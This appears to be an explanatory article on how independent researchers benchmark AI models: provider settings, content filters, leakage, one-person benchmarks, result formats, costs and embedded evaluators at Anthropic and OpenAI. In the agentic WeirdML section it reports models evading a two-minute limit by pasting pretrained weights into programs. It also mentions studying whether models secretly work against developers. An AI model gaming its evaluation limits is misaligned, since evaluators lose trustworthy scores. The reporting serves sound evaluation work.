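Providers accept different settings and don't always report when they ignore one. Potash documented these problems while testing six models from six companies. Google had replaced the numerical reasoning budget for its Gemini 3 models with named levels. A program that still sent a number got no error message, and the model ran at its default level. Three of the six models rejected or ignored the temperature setting. One game went from a win to a loss when Potash reran it unchanged.

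When a provider rejects a setting by name, Potash's harness drops that setting and records this in the results file. It cannot detect settings that a provider silently ignores. For reasoning effort, a simple check is to raise the setting and see whether the token count rises.

Closed services usually return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or nothing. The researcher can count the hidden tokens but cannot read them to see whether the model suspected a test. Counting them takes care, because OpenAI includes reasoning tokens in its output total and xAI reports them separately.

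Many services also withhold token probabilities, so a researcher can't score multiple-choice questions efficiently by reading the probability of each option. They can estimate a probability by asking the same question repeatedly, but if the true value is near 70%, getting within 5 points takes about 320 answers.

Using a dated version name, if one exists, reduces the risk that the provider silently changes the model during a test. Asking the same control questions at the start and end of the test would reveal a large change but probably not a small one.

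Content filters can also distort a score. Potash's longest prompts contained 1,024 paragraphs from Wikipedia. Moonshot AI's service refused any prompt that included a paragraph about Taiwan's navy, a purged Chinese intellectual or a detained Hong Kong activist. Z.ai's service refused prompts that included the one about the activist. Potash found these paragraphs by repeatedly halving the text and resending it. Marking the refusals as wrong answers would have made the models seem worse at reading long texts than they are.

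Testers can lose access. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Everything about benching you were afraid to ask (ft. tool-eval-bench)*, a hobbyist describes a test of closed models that started normally and then returned errors. The models then disappeared from the service. The hobbyist guessed that this was a defence against people who train rival models on the answers. Safety testers have more reason to worry, because a long series of harmful requests looks like misuse.

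Testing a closed model over an API reveals the questions to its provider. Terms of service may forbid training on them, but an outsider can't check whether the provider complies. As a precaution, an evaluator can send closed models only half the questions and keep the other half for downloaded models. If a later closed model does much better on the half its developer has already received than on the other half, leakage is a likely cause, provided the two halves were equally difficult for earlier models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) discusses both evaluators' need to protect their tests and developers' need to protect their models, and explores cryptographic and hardware methods that might do both.

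OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported that month. An outsider who tests the public version's hacking abilities measures the model and its restrictions together. Recording refusals separately from failed attempts helps, but a low score is still weak evidence of what the selected testers can do with the model.

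### Benchmarks run by one person

A single researcher can nevertheless produce results that larger organisations use. htihle's *WeirdML* gives models 17 machine-learning problems with unusual data, such as recognising a shape from 512 points, only some of which belong to the shape. The model writes a program, and the harness runs it for up to two minutes on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. The model then receives the program's output and its accuracy on the test set, and can submit up to four more programs, with the best one counting as its result.

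METR pays the API costs, and Epoch AI includes the results in its benchmark collection and in the capabilities index used for the earlier lag estimates. Each model normally gets five runs per task, which at the costs above totals about $153 for Claude Opus 4.7 and $221 for GPT-5.5. Some expensive models got only two runs per task, and htihle skipped o1-pro because it cost too much.

Counting the best of five scores on the test set makes the results slightly too high. Suppose five programs are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and the test set has 1,000 items. The best of the five will score about 52% on average by luck alone. This affects every model, so it matters less for comparisons than for the scores themselves. The error bars also cover only the variation between runs on these 17 tasks. They do not show how a model would do on a different set. (The documentation is a little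 untidy too. It counts 17 tasks in all, but also six published ones and thirteen new ones.)

In the agentic version, models could explore the data and train programs before submitting. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 got around the two-minute limit by training a model in advance, converting its weights to text and pasting the text into the program they submitted. Opus did this on five tasks and GPT-5.5 on four. htihle disclosed the workaround and let the scores stand, because it broke no rule and seemed to have little effect on them.

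*WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the scores into the time a person would need, and finds that this time horizon doubles about every five months. Claude Opus 4.6 reaches 38 hours, about three times METR's estimate for the same model, and GPT-5 reaches 14.5 hours, more than six times METR's. A language model estimated the human times, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks. If the estimates were all too long by the same factor, the doubling time would still be right, so the trend is more believable than the number of hours for any one model.

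*Validator bench* has a model write a program that checks whether a file follows a format's rules. The first task was TOML 1.0, a format for settings files. The harness compiles the program, runs it on a large set of valid and invalid files, and returns the names of the tests it failed. The model has five turns to improve the program.

A program that rejects every file can pass many of these tests, so the author scored the first version with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

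MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of valid and invalid files the program judges correctly, FP is the number of invalid files it accepts, and FN is the number of valid files it rejects. Suppose there are 200 valid and 400 invalid files. A program that rejects every file has 67% accuracy but an MCC of 0 by convention. A program that accepts 20 invalid files and rejects 20 valid ones has 93% accuracy and an MCC of 0.85.

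The author ran three attempts for the strongest models, 15 for the next group and 20 for compressed models on a home machine. The home results can help people choose which file to download, though they cover only one task. A 397-billion-parameter Qwen model at about 1 bit (107 GB) beat a 122-billion-parameter one at 6 bits (112 GB). The smaller model did about as well at 3 bits as at 6, but much worse at 1 bit.

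GLM-5.2 was too slow to run at home, so the author used a hosting company. *GLM 5.2* places the model slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.6 and roughly level with GPT-5.5.

Validator Bench's first set-up could not compile a non-standard file that GPT models kept using, but the update on YAML 1.2 moved to an environment that accepted it. A change in the harness could raise one model family's scores even if the models stayed the same. *Validator Bench 0.0.2* replaced the software layer shared by all providers because it was prone to bugs. The test files are public, so models may have seen some of them in training.

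Potash's benchmark is a guessing game for two copies of a model. One copy sees up to 1,024 Wikipedia paragraphs and has to identify a secret one by asking yes/no questions. It gets only as many questions as it would need if each one halved the remaining paragraphs. The other copy sees only the secret paragraph and answers. Claude Opus 5 won 28 of 68 games, while the other five models each won between 45 and 56. The 95% Wilson interval for Opus's win rate is 30% to 53%, so its last place is fairly secure on these paragraphs. Potash considers the other five only marginally distinguishable.

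| Benchmark | Sample per model | Cost | Use by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 17 tasks, usually 5 runs each | about $153 to $221 for two recent models | METR's funding, Epoch AI's index |
| Agentic WeirdML | 17 tasks, 2 runs each | $179 for GPT-5.5, $305 for Claude Opus 4.7 | little sign yet |
| Validator Bench, first version | 3, 15 or 20 attempts | API fees, or electricity for local models | little sign yet |
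| Potash's game | 68 games | $363 for all six models | little sign yet |

### What lets strangers trust a small test

Readers of a one-person benchmark cannot rely on an institution's reputation, so they need other reasons to believe the result. The most useful first step is to reproduce a known score, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2. Validator Bench used a looser check, confirming that the strongest models got nearly everything right. That would expose a badly broken harness but could miss a fault that lowers every model's score by a few points.

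Fixing the method before the main test removes the temptation to adjust it until the results look right. Potash revised the prompts four times in trials, then froze them. One revision corrected a serious mistake in the original instructions, which told the answering model to use only the document. The model would therefore answer "no" when asked about Europe if the text was about a Spanish company. Only 21% of the 24 trial answers were "yes", but Potash had expected about half.

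A researcher can make such a promise checkable by depositing the plan publicly with a date. The plan should name the model versions and settings, the number of repeats, the main comparison, and how the analysis will treat refusals and errors. The final score should exclude results from trial runs.

Anyone who publishes a score should also publish the exact version of the harness. The hobbyist on NVIDIA's forum found that version 2.5.0 of tool-eval-bench gave scores 5 to 8 points lower than version 2.0.1. Item-level logs (every prompt, answer and mark) let readers look for this kind of problem. For private questions, the researcher can publish the marks by question number and a checksum that proves which questions existed at the time, then release the text later.

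Error bars are more useful if the author explains what they cover. *Validator Bench* does this well. Its intervals show how much the results would vary if the same models attempted the same tasks again, and the author warns that the intervals do not apply to other programs one might ask a model to write.

An evaluator can invite others to replicate a result at little cost if the code works on their computers. Asking 100 of the 500 questions once each costs a twentieth as much as the original run, or about $75 in the most expensive example above. A sample that small would catch a large mistake, such as an answer key shifted by one line.

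### A common format for results

Evaluators record their results in many different ways, which makes scores hard to compare or reuse. LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has published MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 because different harnesses produced them. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, propose a single format that records such differences next to the score. Each test run becomes a JSON file, a plain-text file with labelled fields, in five parts:

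| Part | What it records | Possible entry for the 500-question test |
|---|---|---|
| Source | who ran the test, and any tie to the developer | own run, independent of the developer |
| Model | name, and the service or engine used | exact version name, developer's API |
| Configuration | settings such as temperature and token limit | temperature 1.0, limit of 32,768 tokens |
| Results | score, scale, direction and uncertainty | 80% correct, higher is better, 95% interval |
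| Items (optional) | prompts, answers and marks | a second file with 2,000 lines |

Converters produce these files from the logs of three common harnesses (HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect AI), so a home researcher who uses one of them has little to enter by hand. An automatic check then looks for missing fields and wrong data types. Accepted records cannot be edited, but contributors can add corrections. When two records conflict, the collection keeps both.

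By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Many lack basic details. Averaged over the 31 source formats, only 23% of results include the temperature and 27% the service or engine that ran the model.

Batzner and colleagues tested the format by rerunning 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and comparing each answer with the official record. On one benchmark, the two sets had no questions in common because a software change had reordered the source data. On another, the official answers from the Pythia models were blank and scored zero, while the new runs produced text and scored slightly higher. Total scores alone would not have revealed either cause.

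The format cannot recover details that nobody recorded, and it does not check whether a score is right. It works best for text tests of a single model. Still, using it takes a home researcher little effort, and a file with every answer is far more useful to others than a percentage in a blog post.

### How cost shapes what people study

Rising costs push independent researchers towards cheaper work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) calls the cost of independent and academic benchmarking prohibitive and says this has helped private firms such as Artificial Analysis grow. These firms test many models but publish only part of what they collect.

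Direct evidence that cost changed a particular study is scattered, but it exists:

- htihle gave three expensive models fewer runs and left out a fourth.
- The author of Validator Bench is considering replacing five turns with one, partly to save money.
- *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) ran each judge model only once to save cost, after finding that three early runs differed by at most 0.6 points.
- OpenAI made a cheaper version of PaperBench, a test of replicating research papers, that skips running the code. Hugging Face says it did so because many groups could not afford the full test.

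Some of these choices harm the result more than others. A single run is reasonable when trials have shown little variation, as in *OSWorld-Pro*, but removing the step where the code runs changes what the test measures.

Researchers also tend to test models well below the frontier. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. In the median paper they could score, the model was 10.45 points behind the best available at the time on Epoch AI's capabilities index. That is more than the 8 or so points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

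This figure is probably too high. Most papers do not give their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated them. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The researchers who gave dates may have been more careful than most and chosen better models, so the true figure for the whole field could lie between the two.

The study did not test why researchers chose weaker models. Plausible reasons include cost, slow publication, lack of access and habit. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, and only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models said whether reasoning was on. A reader could therefore easily mistake the failure of a cheap model with reasoning off for a limit of current AI.

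### Legal protection and subsidised access

A safety tester may break a provider's terms of use simply by running a test, such as trying to get around refusals. Some researchers have therefore proposed a safe harbour, an idea from computer security. The developer would promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and report serious faults privately before publishing them. A promise not to sue is of limited use on its own, because an automatic system can close an account long before a lawyer sees the case. Developers can reasonably object that misusers would claim to be researchers, so most versions need somebody to check applicants or review disputed suspensions.

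Funding is a simpler problem. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that research funders provide API access and make grants conditional on reporting which models and settings a study used. METR's support for WeirdML, at a few hundred dollars per model, is a working example. METR receives access and tokens from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, although its *Featured Research* says METR accepts no payment for evaluating their models. Free tokens still leave an evaluator somewhat dependent on the company it evaluates, and a fund that several companies or a government paid into would reduce that dependence.

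Unreleased models are harder to share. One commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* proposed that once ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should have access too. Anthropic had said that working with METR took significant scientific and engineering support. The commenter attributes this to METR needing a stable service while Anthropic was rebuilding its systems. Supporting evaluators should take less work once a company has built a standard way to give them access.

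### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. An API customer can find out what a released model does, but an embedded evaluator might also learn how training produced that behaviour and what unreleased models do.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material.

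Other evaluators get less. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need its approval to publish. Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. This concern is hard to dismiss because details of how a company trains its models may be both valuable to competitors and necessary for judging the risk.

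Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

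OpenAI announced its programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. For example, Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

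Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but may not request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

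Critics say this falls short of the access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that the assessors have very narrow tasks, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

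The critics are right that this is not employee-level access, because an employee can ordinarily talk to colleagues without prior approval. It is still much more access than an API gives, since the four organisations can between them examine training data, source code and unreleased model versions. But the companies choose who gets this access, and neither programme protects a person at home whose account is suspended during a safety test.
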